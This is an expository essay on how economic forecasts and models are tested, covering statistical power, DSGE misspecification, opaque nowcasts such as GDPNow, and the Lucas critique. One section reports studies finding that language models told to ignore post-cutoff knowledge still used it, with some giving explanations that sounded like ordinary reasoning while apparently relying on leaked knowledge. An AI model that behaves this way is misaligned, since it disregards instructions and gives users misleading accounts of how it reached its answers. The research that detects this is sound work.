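variance of d = 2 × (1² + 0.9²) − 4 × 0.9² × 1 × 0.9 = 0.704

To have an 80% chance of detecting B's lead, the test needs:

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.704 / 0.1² ≈ 435 quarters

That is 109 years. The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 provides the 80% power. A weather centre that issues four forecasts a day would collect 435 in 109 days, although they wouldn't be fully independent.

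The high correlation between the errors shortens the wait, because shared surprises largely cancel out, as in the weather comparisons. If the errors were uncorrelated, the variance of d would be 3.62 and the wait would be about 560 years.

A bigger lead is much easier to detect. If B's variance is 0.7, which makes the root-mean-square error 16% lower, the mean of d rises to 0.3 and its variance is 0.712. The test then needs about 49 quarters, or 12 years. Edge and Gürkaynak's main comparison covered 52 quarters, enough to detect a gap of that size. Under the same assumptions, it would have had only about a 22% chance of detecting the smaller gap. Consistent with this, the DSGE model was significantly better than the Bayesian VAR at most horizons, but the test found no significant difference between it and the Greenbook.

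Real forecast errors are also correlated from one quarter to the next. If a forecaster predicts growth over the coming year every quarter, each forecast shares three of its four quarters with the next, and a single oil shock can spoil several in a row. The Diebold–Mariano test allows for this by using a larger variance, so it takes longer to find the better forecaster. If neighbouring values of d have a correlation of r, and the correlation fades at a steady rate over longer gaps, the number of quarters needed grows by a factor of (1 + r) / (1 − r). When r is 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 109 years become more than three centuries and the 12 years become 37.

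The calculation also assumes that B's lead never changes. A test that began 109 years ago would have started under the gold standard and run through wartime price controls to floating exchange rates. A forecaster who was better in one of these periods may not be better in another. Giacomini warns that two models can appear equal on average because each was ahead half the time. Gürkaynak and colleagues looked for such reversals by repeating the test on a moving window of about seven years. This can show when one model overtook the other, but each window holds only about 28 quarters, so the test can detect only large differences in accuracy.

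Recessions alone provide even less data, since the United States has had only about a dozen since 1945. Suppose two forecasters, A and B, had made forecasts for all 12. B would need to be closer to the truth in at least 10 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If B had a 75% chance of being closer in each recession, which would be a remarkable advantage, B would still have only a 39% chance of being closer in 10 or more. Adding other countries helps less than their number suggests, because the recessions of 2008–09 and 2020 hit most of them at once.

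### How well forecasts expose a false model

In a real contest nobody knows which model is true, but in a simulation the researchers choose the true model. Minford describes a simulation that he, Yongdeng Xu and Peng Zhou ran for *How good are out of sample forecasting Tests on DSGE models?* (2014). They assumed that the Smets–Wouters model was exactly right and used it to generate many artificial economic histories, each about as long as the samples in the real contests. Then they made false versions of the model by alternately raising and lowering its parameters by a set percentage, so a "3% misspecified" version has parameters that are alternately 3% too high and 3% too low.

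They tested each version in two ways. The first was a forecasting contest against a VAR, scored with the Diebold–Mariano test. The second was indirect inference, which uses data already in hand. The researcher fits a simple statistical model to the actual data, for example by measuring how strongly this quarter's inflation depends on last quarter's interest rate. The researcher then runs the structural model many times and fits the same statistical model to each simulated history. The test rejects the structural model if the estimates from the actual data fall outside the range that the simulations usually produce.

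The table shows how often each test rejected the model on growth, inflation and interest rates together. Both tests are set to reject a true model 5% of the time.

| Misspecification | Forecasts 4 quarters ahead | Forecasts 8 quarters ahead | Indirect inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (true model) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3% | 9.4% | 5.2% | 52.1% |
| 5% | 15.3% | 6.0% | 87.3% |
| 10% | 36.2% | 9.8% | 100.0% |
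| 20% | 99.8% | 90.7% | 100.0% |

At 3% misspecification, the forecast test did little better than rejecting models at random. Minford's explanation is that a DSGE model's forecasts also depend on its recent errors. If the parameters are wrong, the errors grow to offset part of the mistake, and the model projects them into the future, which partly corrects its forecasts. The false model then begins to behave like a flexible statistical one. Indirect inference doesn't help a false model in this way, because larger errors make its simulated histories less like the real one.

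The forecast test was also poor at identifying a good model. In this experiment, a version with 7% misspecification forecast exactly as well as the VAR a year ahead, so any version closer to the truth forecast better than the VAR. Yet even the true model beat the VAR significantly in only 16.7% of the artificial histories.

Minford argues that a model that passes indirect inference would be reliable both for forecasting and for judging policy. The simulation supports a narrower claim, because its false models had the right equations with the wrong numbers, whereas the models of 2007 lacked a financial sector. Minford also accepts that a different "true" model might lead to different conclusions. Indirect inference tests a model against past data, which economists have often already seen when they design the model. Two models with different mechanisms might both pass and yet predict different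 effects from the same change of policy. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on forecasts alone.

### When good policy leaves little to forecast

A good thermostat keeps a house near 20 degrees all winter. Even an engineer who understands the boiler perfectly can't predict the temperature much better than someone who writes "20" every day, because the thermostat has already removed the predictable changes.

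Edge and Gürkaynak apply this argument to central banks. If a central bank forecasts inflation above its target, it raises interest rates until the forecast returns to the target. If it succeeds, inflation misses the target only because of surprises, which by definition nobody can forecast. Most of the contest fell in the Great Moderation, an unusually stable period that began in the mid-1980s, when US inflation behaved much like random noise around a constant. An earlier study by Christina and David Romer had found the Greenbook excellent at predicting inflation, but that study covered years when inflation varied widely, so there was more to predict.

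A correct model could therefore have a poor forecasting record and still accurately predict what would happen if the bank acted differently. In a shorter article on their findings, Edge and Gürkaynak say the interesting question is whether a model can predict what inflation would do if a central bank held rates constant for a year. The contest can't test this, because the bank didn't hold rates constant.

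The argument can be used just as well to defend wrong models. A model in which inflation is pure noise, and interest rates have no effect on it, also implies that nobody can forecast it. Edge and Gürkaynak acknowledge this, and conclude that forecasts from such a calm period don't test a model at all. They also note that the Smets–Wouters model doesn't imply perfectly unpredictable inflation, because stabilising prices in that model can conflict with stabilising wages and output. They left the question of how much the model should be able to predict to later work. The thermostat argument also doesn't apply to 2008 and 2009, when policy didn't keep output steady and there was a great deal to forecast.

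### Running a language model on past recessions

Testing a forecasting model on past recessions avoids the wait for new ones. Economists do this with their own models by re-estimating them on only the data available at the time. This is much harder with a large language model, which learns to predict the next word from an enormous body of text. That text includes newspapers, histories and economic papers about the 2008 crisis, so a model given the figures for mid-2008 and asked for a forecast may reproduce what happened next. This false accuracy is called lookahead bias.

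Researchers often try to prevent this by instructing the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, devised a way to check whether the instruction works. In one example, they told a model the date was 15 May 2005, gave it the latest US interest rate, growth and inflation, and asked for the interest rate a year later. They then gave it the same three numbers but said the date was 15 February 2030. In both cases they told it to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002. A model that obeyed would have the same information either way, so its forecasts should be about the same.

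They ran this test on Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, with 80 starting dates from 2005 to 2025 and 100 forecasts for each real and fake date. All three failed on interest rates, inflation and growth. The gaps were especially noticeable around 2007–09 and 2020, the periods a test on recessions would most depend on.

The figures for November 2008 showed growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. With the real date attached, the models mostly interpreted them as the start of a recession. With the fake date, their forecasts put more emphasis on inflation. DeepSeek's explanations for its pessimistic real-date forecasts often sounded like ordinary economic reasoning, and only the comparison with the fake date gave reason to suspect that it was using knowledge of later events. Qwen used such knowledge openly in a second version of the test, which moved the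 cutoff up to the forecast date. Its forecast from the August 2008 data cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

That second version can also detect context bias. A model has a great deal of information about the world of 2015 beyond what is in the prompt, but it will have much less about the world after its release. Its forecasts for 2015 could therefore look better than its future ones even if no information from after the forecast date leaked in.

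A model without lookahead bias might still fail the test because it responds differently to different dates. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for this by varying only the future date. Qwen's growth forecasts changed with the month, but in most of the cases they examined, the effect was too small to explain the gaps. They tested three models from 2025 with one style of prompt, so newer models might do better. A model that passed could still have a leak that affected the real and fake dates equally.

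Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure the model's memory more directly. They give it a company's name and a date, with no news at all, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day or whether the answer is unknown. Their measure, Lookahead Propensity, is the probability that the model gives to a definite answer:

Lookahead Propensity = P(up) + P(down)

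Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 for Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares soared after news of a government loan. The model's average propensity dropped almost to zero for dates after December 2023, when its training data ended.

Gao and colleagues then gave the model real headlines and asked it to predict the next day's returns. Its predictions were more informative for companies and dates where its propensity was high, and the extra accuracy disappeared after December 2023. They found a similar pattern when the model predicted companies' capital spending. The method suits share prices because there are thousands of companies and trading days to compare. A test on a dozen recessions, almost all of them famous, would have hardly any low-memory cases to compare with the high-memory ones.

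The cleanest remedy for look-ahead bias in recession forecasts is to train a language model only on text written before a set date. Gao and colleagues describe one such model, by Kelly and others, that has 4 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of date-filtered text. Eliseev and Seleznev point out that the date-limited models they know of are several orders of magnitude smaller than leading models. A small model's results may not carry over to a large one. Merchant and Levy (2025) say in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* that retraining a leading model for each past date would probably cost too much. There may also not be enough old text, since developers collected much of today's training data recently.

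Merchant and Levy propose to leave the large model as it is and adjust its answers. They train one small model on the knowledge to be forgotten and another on the knowledge to be kept. Each time the large model is about to choose a word, their method changes the word's score:

new score = large model's score + α × (score from the "keep" model − score from the "forget" model)

The number α sets the strength of the correction. A word that only the "forget" model favours becomes less likely. The method greatly reduced one model's recall of company mergers and hardly affected its general ability, but it can work badly when the small models predict an answer in a different format. Merchant and Levy didn't try it on recessions, which would be harder to remove because the 2008 crisis affected what people wrote about almost every part of the economy.

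Researchers can avoid the problem by scoring a model only on events after its release, but then they get only four new quarters of data a year. A model whose training data was perfectly limited by date would let them test it fairly on past recessions. But there have been only about a dozen since 1945, and they would provide weaker evidence if developers had tried many versions and reported the best.

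## Opaque nowcasts at central banks and statistical agencies

Someone forecasting a recession often can't tell whether one has already begun. The US government publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends, so officials who set interest rates in March have no official growth figure for the year so far. Economists fill the gap with nowcasts, which are estimates of the economy's present or very recent state. Some central banks now use machine-learning models for nowcasts and short-term forecasts, and nobody can follow those models' calculations line by line.

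### How one new figure changes the estimate

Data on a quarter arrive at different times. Business surveys come out before the month they cover is over, job figures soon after it ends, and full trade figures more than a month later. Some inputs are daily, such as the sentiment scores that Ashwin, Kalamara and Saiz (2021) derived from articles in fifteen European newspapers for *Nowcasting euro area GDP with news sentiment*.

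A bridge model connects monthly figures to quarterly growth through a fixed equation. Here is an invented one, with growth at an annual rate:

GDP growth = 1 + 4 × (average monthly growth of factory output)

Suppose factory output grew by 0.3% in January and February, and the model assumes 0.3% for March. The nowcast is 2.2%. Then the March figure comes in at −0.3%. The average drops to 0.1%, and anyone can trace the effect:

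change in nowcast = weight × (new figure − expected figure) = 4/3 × (−0.3 − 0.3) = −0.8

The new estimate is 1.4%. A factor model extends this idea to dozens of indicators. It estimates a few movements they share and uses those to predict the figures still missing.

A random forest has no such equation and instead averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree sorts past quarters into small groups through a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether factory growth was below 0.2%, and predicts the average outcome in the group that matches the current quarter. Suppose the March figure moves the quarter into a different group in 30 out of every 100 trees, and those trees' predictions fall from 2.2% to 0.2%. The forest's estimate then falls by 0.6 percentage points. If the business survey had been stronger, the same March figure might not have changed the estimate at all.

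This flexibility is useful because economies don't always respond in proportion to shocks. Firms may raise prices much faster after a large shock than after a small one, as the European Central Bank (ECB) notes in explaining its forest model. But the flexibility also leaves readers without a single weight to check.

### The gold in the trade figures

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs a readable nowcast called GDPNow, which estimates 13 components of US GDP from incoming data and adds them up. On 28 February 2025, its estimate of first-quarter growth fell from 2.3% to −1.5%. The bank publishes each component's contribution to growth, and that of net exports (exports minus imports) fell from −0.41 to −3.70 percentage points. Trade therefore accounted for about 3.3 points of the 3.8-point fall.

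Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up spending and subtracting imports, because some of the spending goes on foreign goods. An imported car adds to both, so it cancels out. A gold bar that its owner moves from a London vault to a New York one adds to imports but not to spending. Official GDP leaves such gold out, but GDPNow subtracted it. Owners were shipping gold to the United States ahead of possible tariffs, as Pendered (2025) recounts in *GDPNow*.

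Imports of gold bars rose from $2.1 billion in November to $28.7 billion in January, but the increase was hard to identify in the trade data. Higgins explains in *The Switch* (2025) that the early trade report included the bars in "industrial supplies and materials" without a breakdown. Even in the later, full report, the gold line looked normal because the bars were classed as "finished metal shapes". Evidence of the gold imports came from other sources, including press reports and Swiss export statistics. By 3 March, the economics blog Calculated Risk had connected the published drop in net exports to gold in *A Comment on GDPNow* (2025).

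Higgins, who developed GDPNow, changed the code to remove gold, and from 6 March the Atlanta Fed published both versions. On 12 March the corrected model estimated growth of 0.4%, while the standard one still showed a contraction of 1.6%. The table compares each version's last nowcast with the first official estimate, using figures from the Atlanta Fed (2025) and Higgins's *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (2025).

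| | Standard model | Gold-adjusted model | First official estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | −2.7% | −1.5% | −0.3% |
| Contribution of net exports | −5.26 | −4.05 | −4.83 |
| Contribution of inventories | +0.30 | +0.30 | +2.25 |

The correction halved the overall error, from 2.4 points to 1.2. But the standard model was closer on net exports, the component the correction was meant to fix. The corrected model underestimated the trade drag and greatly underestimated the build-up in inventories, and the two errors partly offset each other. One quarter's result is therefore poor evidence for the correction. A better argument for it is that official GDP excludes this gold, a fact economists could establish before any outcome was known.

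The published breakdown pointed people to trade in February and to inventories in April, but they needed knowledge from outside the model to identify the role of gold. A random forest might have reacted less to the record imports, because it can only average outcomes in its training data. That smaller reaction would have been luck, and it wouldn't have given anyone a reason to look for gold in vaults.

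### A target that moves

The inventory error was unusual because it came from a judgement by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles GDP. The bureau had adjusted its March inventory figures to allow for the surge in imports, and Higgins cites an estimate that this added 1.2 points to growth. GDPNow therefore had to predict a decision by statisticians as well as the state of the economy.

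First estimates of GDP always contain some guesswork. According to research cited in de Bondt and Sun's *Enhancing GDP nowcasts with ChatGPT*, data on about a quarter of US GDP are missing at the first release. Statisticians estimate the missing part from past trends and related figures, then revise the result for years. By September 2025 the official figure for the first quarter had moved from −0.3% to −0.6%, which cut the corrected model's error from 1.2 points to 0.9. That 0.3-point revision is large relative to GDPNow's final error, which averaged 0.65 points from 2021 to early 2025 and 0.51 before the pandemic.

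Researchers who score a nowcast against the first estimate reward it for matching the provisional values that statisticians use in place of missing data. If they score it against the final figure, they have to wait for revisions, which may change which model looks better.

Some information is never collected. Fewer people answer official surveys than in the past, and Britain's statistics office suspended its usual unemployment estimates in October 2023 because too few households were responding. The US government shutdown of late 2025 stopped the household survey for October, so the country has no official unemployment rate for that month, and later revisions cannot supply one.

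### Tested gains at central banks

In a study published by the ECB, De Bondt and Sun tested whether a language model could improve euro-area nowcasts. They took the two-page press releases that accompany the Purchasing Managers' Index, a monthly survey of about 5,000 companies, and asked ChatGPT to score the economic activity described in each from −4 to +4. They then added a fraction of the quarter's average score to either the ECB staff's nowcast or the first official GDP figure.

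The abstract reports gains of about 20%, excluding the two most recent years. In the detailed results for 2016 to 2022, the added score cut the root-mean-square error by 17% to 18% relative to the first official estimate, but by only 8% to 9% relative to the staff's nowcasts. In 2023 and 2024, it increased the error relative to both, which De Bondt and Sun attribute to unusually small errors in the two benchmarks.

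Lookahead bias is another possible explanation, because the version used, GPT-4o, was trained on text that ran into 2023. The gains disappeared at about the time that text ended, but two years are too few to tell the explanations apart.

The ECB's main machine-learning model for inflation is a quantile regression forest. An ordinary random forest averages the outcomes of past cases it groups with the current one, while this model keeps their full distribution. If outcomes above 4% carry a tenth of the total weight, the model gives a 10% chance of inflation above 4%. *Density forecasts of inflation* (Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, 2023) describes the model and reports that, in its tests, the forecasts were competitive with those from the best linear models and surveys of forecasters.

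The ECB has used the forest in preparing its interest-rate decisions since late 2022, according to Investor.bg's *AI принуждава централните банки да преосмислят инфлацията и лихвените проценти*, which reports on an ECB blog post. In the second and fourth quarters of 2025, the model signalled that core inflation, which leaves out volatile prices such as energy and food, might exceed the official projections. Core inflation then exceeded them by about 0.2 percentage points. Two correct warnings are encouraging, but their value depends on how often the model gives false alarms.

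The Bank of England has also used machine learning to forecast services inflation, as Wadhwa reports in *21% of surveyed banks, institutions implementing/developing AI*. In a 2024 review for the Bank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, criticised its outdated forecasting software and the weaknesses of its main economic model. His criticisms were of conventional tools, so they are not evidence for or against machine learning.

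Surveys suggest that most central banks are adding such models without replacing their existing ones. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) surveyed 60 jurisdictions in late 2024. *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about a quarter of AI uses had reached full production, with nowcasting among the more developed. Respondents expected AI to affect monetary policy less than cyber security, statistics or research. *Banki centralne stawiają na AI. Cyberbezpieczeństwo przed polityką pieniężną* (CEO Magazyn Polska, 2026) reports the same pattern in newer BIS findings. *Central banks complement traditional models with AI* (Central Banking, 2026) reports that most of the 31 central banks in a separate survey still rely on traditional models, though most economics departments now use machine learning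 alongside them.

### Checking a machine that sorts answers

Statistical agencies use learned models for work that is much easier to verify. When someone writes on a form "I look after toddlers at a nursery", the agency must assign the answer one of several hundred occupation codes. A model can learn to do this from answers that people have already coded, and the agency can send human coders the cases where the model is least certain.

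To check the results, the agency draws a random sample and has experts code it without seeing the machine's codes. If the experts' codes match the machine's on 940 of 1,000 answers, the agreement rate is 94%, with a margin of about 1.5 points. The test takes days and yields a thousand nearly independent outcomes. The rate needs careful interpretation because experts also disagree with each other, and a high overall rate can hide poor results for rare jobs. New occupations also appear, so the agency has to keep drawing fresh samples.

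Imputation, which fills in missing answers, is harder to check. A model might estimate a missing income from the person's age, job and region. Statisticians can test it by hiding incomes they know and comparing the model's estimates with them. But those incomes all come from people who answered. If people who refuse to answer earn more than otherwise similar people, the model can pass the test and still underestimate the missing incomes. Only an outside source, such as tax records, would expose the error.

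Agencies and central banks also use learned models to find suspicious entries. Fintech News Switzerland describes using isolation forests on data about derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and flags the entries that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. A person can then check each flagged entry, so it matters little that the method is hard to follow.

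### Can officials use a model they can't read?

The case for accepting an opaque nowcast is that officials consult it alongside other evidence. They need an accurate estimate of current growth, and a model with a good record supplies one even if nobody can follow how it works. Officials already depend on expert judgement that nobody has written down as an equation. Lenza and colleagues found that their forest model's central forecasts closely track the ECB's own, including where those depart from what linear models would predict. Since most of the ECB's models are linear, they suggest that these departures come from the staff's judgement.

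Critics answer that officials must justify their decisions to the public and notice when an old relationship stops holding. An economist who makes a judgement can at least answer a colleague's question about gold. A track record is also a weaker safeguard for nowcasts than for weather forecasts, because with only four outcomes a year it may take decades to tell which of two good models is better. Until then, checking a nowcast piece by piece against other knowledge is one of the few tests available, and GDPNow's published breakdown made that possible within days. The objection is weaker when the opaque model is one of several and staff investigate whenever it departs from the others.

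Shapley values are a partial remedy. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members, and analysts now use them to divide a prediction among a model's inputs. The analysts start from the model's average prediction, reveal the inputs one at a time and record how much each one changes the prediction. Each input's effect depends on the order, so they average it over all possible orders.

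Suppose a model predicts growth of 2.0% on average. It predicts 1.0% if only the import figures are known, 1.8% if only a business survey is known, and 0.4% with both. Then:

share of imports = ½ × [(1.0 − 2.0) + (0.4 − 1.8)] = −1.2

share of survey = ½ × [(1.8 − 2.0) + (0.4 − 1.0)] = −0.4

The shares add up to −1.6, the total change from 2.0 to 0.4. With 60 inputs there are far too many orders to try, so software samples them or uses shortcuts. Analysts must also decide what value to use for an input that is still "unknown". Drawing values at random from other quarters can create impossible combinations, such as booming factories that use hardly any electricity. Other choices lead to different shares.

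Shapley values describe how a model calculates its estimate, which may not match what causes changes in the economy. Applied to GDPNow on 28 February 2025, they would have attributed most of the fall in its growth estimate to imports. That would have been correct about the model, but those imports included gold moved between vaults, which had not reduced American output. If two indicators rise and fall together, the share attributed to each also depends on which one the model relies on, even if neither affects growth.

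Shapley shares would still have pointed economists to the trade data, much as GDPNow's own table did. But Higgins could find the inventory error in April because GDPNow's contributions correspond to components that the government later measures. Shapley shares can't be checked this way because no agency publishes official figures for them.

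## The Phillips curve and the Lucas critique

A central bank needs a model to predict what would happen if it changed policy, as well as to estimate current growth accurately. A model can forecast well for years and still get the effects of a policy change wrong. The best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to be high when unemployment is low.

A. W. Phillips published the curve in 1958, using British records of wages and unemployment going back to 1861. Two years later, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew one for US prices and described it as a menu of choices, though they warned that it might shift. The large forecasting models of the 1960s included the same trade-off. Governments seemed able to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation.

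Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued in the late 1960s that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment wouldn't last. Workers might agree to a 3% raise because they expect prices to rise by 2%. If prices rise by 6% instead, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. But at the next negotiation the workers ask for 7%, and the firms lose their reason for the extra hiring.

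In 1969 the United States had unemployment of 3.5% and inflation of 5.5%. In 1975 unemployment was 8.5% and inflation was 9.1%. Friedman and Phelps had made their argument before this happened, which counts in its favour. But the figures don't prove it, because oil prices had roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, and expensive oil can raise both inflation and unemployment whatever people expect.

### Accurate forecasts, wrong advice

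In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas turned the dispute into a general argument about economic models. These models describe how people behave, such as how much of a pay rise they save. People's behaviour depends partly on what they expect, and their expectations depend on policy. If the policy changes, their behaviour changes too, and estimates made under the old policy no longer apply. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

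A small example shows how it works. Let y be the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, π the inflation rate and πe the rate people expect:

y = b × (π − πe), with b = 0.5

Only unexpected inflation raises output. Suppose the central bank delivers 2% inflation on average, with some variation from year to year, and people have learned to expect 2%. Then:

y = 0.5 × (π − 2) = −1 + 0.5π

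An economist who has records of output and inflation, but not of expectations, will recover the equation y = −1 + 0.5π. The equation is correct for this economy. When inflation happens to be 3%, output is 0.5% above normal, as predicted. The equation will also pass an out-of-sample test on the next ten years of data, as long as the bank keeps to its policy.

Now the government asks what would happen if the bank raised average inflation to 6%. The economist puts 6 into the equation, gets −1 + 3 = 2, and predicts a lasting 2% gain in output. But once people expect 6%, the gain is 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0, and the country is left with three times the inflation.

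Higher inflation can raise output for a while. If people still expect 2% inflation in the first year, output rises by 2%, and if they expect 4% in the second year, it is still 1% above normal. Lucas accordingly thought that the Phillips curves of his day had roughly forecast the early phase of the 1970s inflation, but not the shift that followed. Lowering inflation again has the opposite effect. If the bank returns to 2% while people still expect 6%, output falls 2% below normal and stays low until their expectations change.

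Policy can alter the slope as well. In Lucas's own version, sellers see the price of what they sell but not the general price level, so when their price rises they must guess whether demand for their product has grown or all prices are rising. The slope depends on that guess:

slope = β × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level, σ² is the variance of unexpected changes in the general level, and β is how strongly sellers respond to a price rise they believe is limited to their own product. With β = 1 and equal variances, the slope is 0.5. If an erratic policy triples σ², the slope falls to 0.25, because sellers attribute most price rises to general inflation and don't respond.

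Forecasters could miss all this because they kept adjusting their models. When an equation's errors ran in one direction, they changed its constant term by the average error. In the example, the old equation predicts output 2% above normal after the switch to 6% inflation, but output is normal. After a few such misses, the forecaster subtracts 2 from the constant term and the forecasts are accurate again. Lucas didn't dispute the accuracy of forecasts made this way, but he argued that it was no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a different policy.

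Ignoring how expectations affect behavior can produce large errors in predicting a policy's effects. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how US firms would respond to an investment tax credit, assuming that firms treat every tax change as permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to end next year has a reason to buy machines now. For a credit that typically lasts one year and is then absent for five, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as their method implied, though he thought more realistic delays would reduce the ratio somewhat.

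Successful predictions under one policy rule therefore can't validate advice to change the rule. This also limits what we can learn from the forecasting contests between DSGE models and the Federal Reserve's staff. Lucas's remedy was to model how behaviour depends on the policy rule. He thought this could work only for rules the public understands, because economists can't predict how people will respond to a policy that those people can't predict themselves.

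### Did the old equations shift?

The Keynesian economists who had built the models replied that Lucas had described a possibility without measuring it. Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues report in *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* that Franco Modigliani objected only to how Lucas applied the principle that people react to policy, not to the principle itself. Edmond Malinvaud thought people take account of a policy change only when it affects them directly. Lucas and his ally Thomas Sargent accepted in 1979 that economists would have to use data to determine whether a given model's parameters stay fixed when policy changes.

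Younger Keynesians, including Alan Blinder and Robert Gordon, then looked for breaks in the Phillips curve after known changes in policy. Goutsmedt and colleagues recount that these economists dismissed the Lucas critique on empirical grounds, because it didn't seem to explain why inflation and unemployment were both high in the 1970s.

Estrella and Fuhrer, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Boston, tested both kinds of model in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* (1999). They first checked whether policy had changed. They estimated a rule for how the Fed set interest rates up to the third quarter of 1979, then used it to predict later rates. The typical error rose from 0.77 to 1.85 percentage points. One formal test found a break in 1979 and another didn't, but the Fed had openly changed its procedures that October, so they assumed a break had occurred.

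Estrella and Fuhrer compared equations in which people look ahead, as Lucas recommended, with equations that use only past data. The backward-looking Phillips curve accounted for 81% of the variation in inflation from 1966 to 1997, while the forward-looking one accounted for none. They also reported that some forward-looking models may be less stable across policy regimes than backward-looking ones. A model that assumes people plan rationally can still break down when policy changes if it gets their aims or expectations wrong.

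These results don't refute Lucas, because a test can easily miss a real shift. In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) simulated an economy in which the critique is true by construction. People look ahead, and the central bank changes its rule by about as much as economists think the Fed did. When he fitted a backward-looking model to the simulated data and tested it for breaks, the model usually appeared stable. The policy changes were too modest, and their effect on behaviour too weak, to show up in a sample of realistic length.

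In the earlier example, suppose average inflation rises from 2% to 2.5%. Once people adjust, the constant in the economist's equation moves by 0.25. If other influences move output by about 1.5% in a typical quarter, and the economist has 40 independent quarters under each policy, the standard error of the estimated change is about 0.34, even if the slope is known, so the shift is too small to detect. A rise to 6% would move the constant by 2, about six standard errors, which would be easy to detect. An equation can therefore pass every test on small past policy changes and fail badly on a larger one.

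Structural models are also vulnerable to the critique. Sergi, in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, quotes reports from the central banks of Israel and Switzerland that present the models' basis in individual choice as protection against it. But Sergi also cites several economists who argue that DSGE models are vulnerable, including Charles Plosser, who helped develop the models' predecessors. For example, many DSGE models treat the share of firms that can change their prices in a given quarter as fixed. Firms reprice more often when inflation is high, so a policy that raised inflation would change that share.

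### Counterfactuals from measured surprises

A newer method tries to answer the Lucas critique without committing to one structural model. It uses policy shocks, which are a central bank's surprise departures from its usual rule. Economists can treat these surprises much like experiments and estimate how output and inflation respond.

In an older version of the idea, Christopher Sims and Tao Zha imposed a new rule on past data by adding a new surprise in every period. The people in that calculation never learn that the rule has changed, so Lucas's objection still applies. In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) instead combine several shocks at the start, including news about future interest rates, so that the whole expected path of rates matches the path under the new rule.

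*Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression* (Fujiwara and Pagan, 2024) works through an example with two equations. A rise in costs pushes up inflation for two periods, and the central bank normally raises its interest rate by 1.1 points for each point of inflation. An economist wants to know what inflation would have been if the bank had left the rate alone. The economist knows how the economy responds to a surprise rise in the rate and to a rise announced one period ahead, and looks for multiples of these two rises that together cancel the bank's usual reaction.

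| | Rate now | Rate next period | Inflation now | Inflation next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost shock under the usual rule | +0.77 | +0.52 | +0.70 | +0.48 |
| Surprise rise × −2.19 | −1.04 | 0 | +1.04 | 0 |
| Announced rise × −1.10 | +0.27 | −0.52 | +0.25 | +0.52 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | +1.99 | +1.00 |

The negative multiples turn the rises into cuts. Solving the two equations directly with a fixed rate gives the same inflation, 1.99 and then 1.00. The economist got the right answer without knowing the equations because people in this economy expect the rate to stay fixed from the start, as they would under the new rule.

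The method rests on two main assumptions. The first is that policy influences people only through the current and expected path of the interest rate. This fails if, for example, people take a rate rise as a sign that the central bank knows something about the economy that they don't. The second is that effects are proportional, so that a rise twice as large does twice as much, in good times and bad. Because of this second assumption, McKay and Wolf consider the method less suitable for changes in the inflation target, such as the move from 2% to 6% in Lucas's problem.

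The method also needs more kinds of policy surprise, or shock, than economists have measured. Reproducing every possible path of interest rates over 20 quarters would take 20 distinct shocks. McKay and Wolf had two, one with a brief effect on rates and one with a more gradual effect, and looked for the combination that came closest to each new rule. They could approximate four of the five rules they tried quite well, but not the fifth, a fixed interest rate.

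Fujiwara and Pagan doubt that economists can measure even those shocks reliably. Their example has three kinds of shock but only two observed series, inflation and the interest rate, so economists can't recover all three shocks from the series alone. They can use outside information to separate the shocks, but then the answer depends on whether that information is sound.

### Two disinflations

Paul Volcker became chair of the Federal Reserve in August 1979 and soon tightened policy sharply. Two recessions followed. Consumer prices rose by 13.3% in the year to December 1979 and by 3.8% in the year to December 1982, while unemployment climbed from 6% to 10.8%.

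Paul Romer's *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* (2016) treats these years as strong evidence that monetary policy affects output. The Fed set out to reduce inflation, interest rates rose well above the inflation rate, output fell and inflation came down. Romer criticizes models that attribute recessions to unexplained shocks and leave the central bank almost no role. He also argues that the identifying assumptions in later DSGE models were no more credible than those Lucas and Sargent condemned in the 1970s, and were harder for outsiders to see.

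But other things changed besides the Fed's policy. The US government imposed credit controls in the spring of 1980, and oil prices began to fall in 1981. Output grew strongly in 1983 and 1984, although interest rates were still well above inflation. Tight money presumably had some effect, but it is hard to say how much of the recession and the fall in inflation it caused.

The episode is even harder to use as a test of the Lucas critique. The equation in the earlier example implies that almost no output would have been lost if people had believed at once that inflation would fall, but the loss was severe. A Keynesian can conclude that expectations follow past inflation slowly, as the old models assumed. A follower of Lucas can answer that the public had seen earlier attempts to control inflation fail, so they had good reason to doubt this one. Economists would need to know what people would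 have expected from a Fed they trusted to decide between these explanations.

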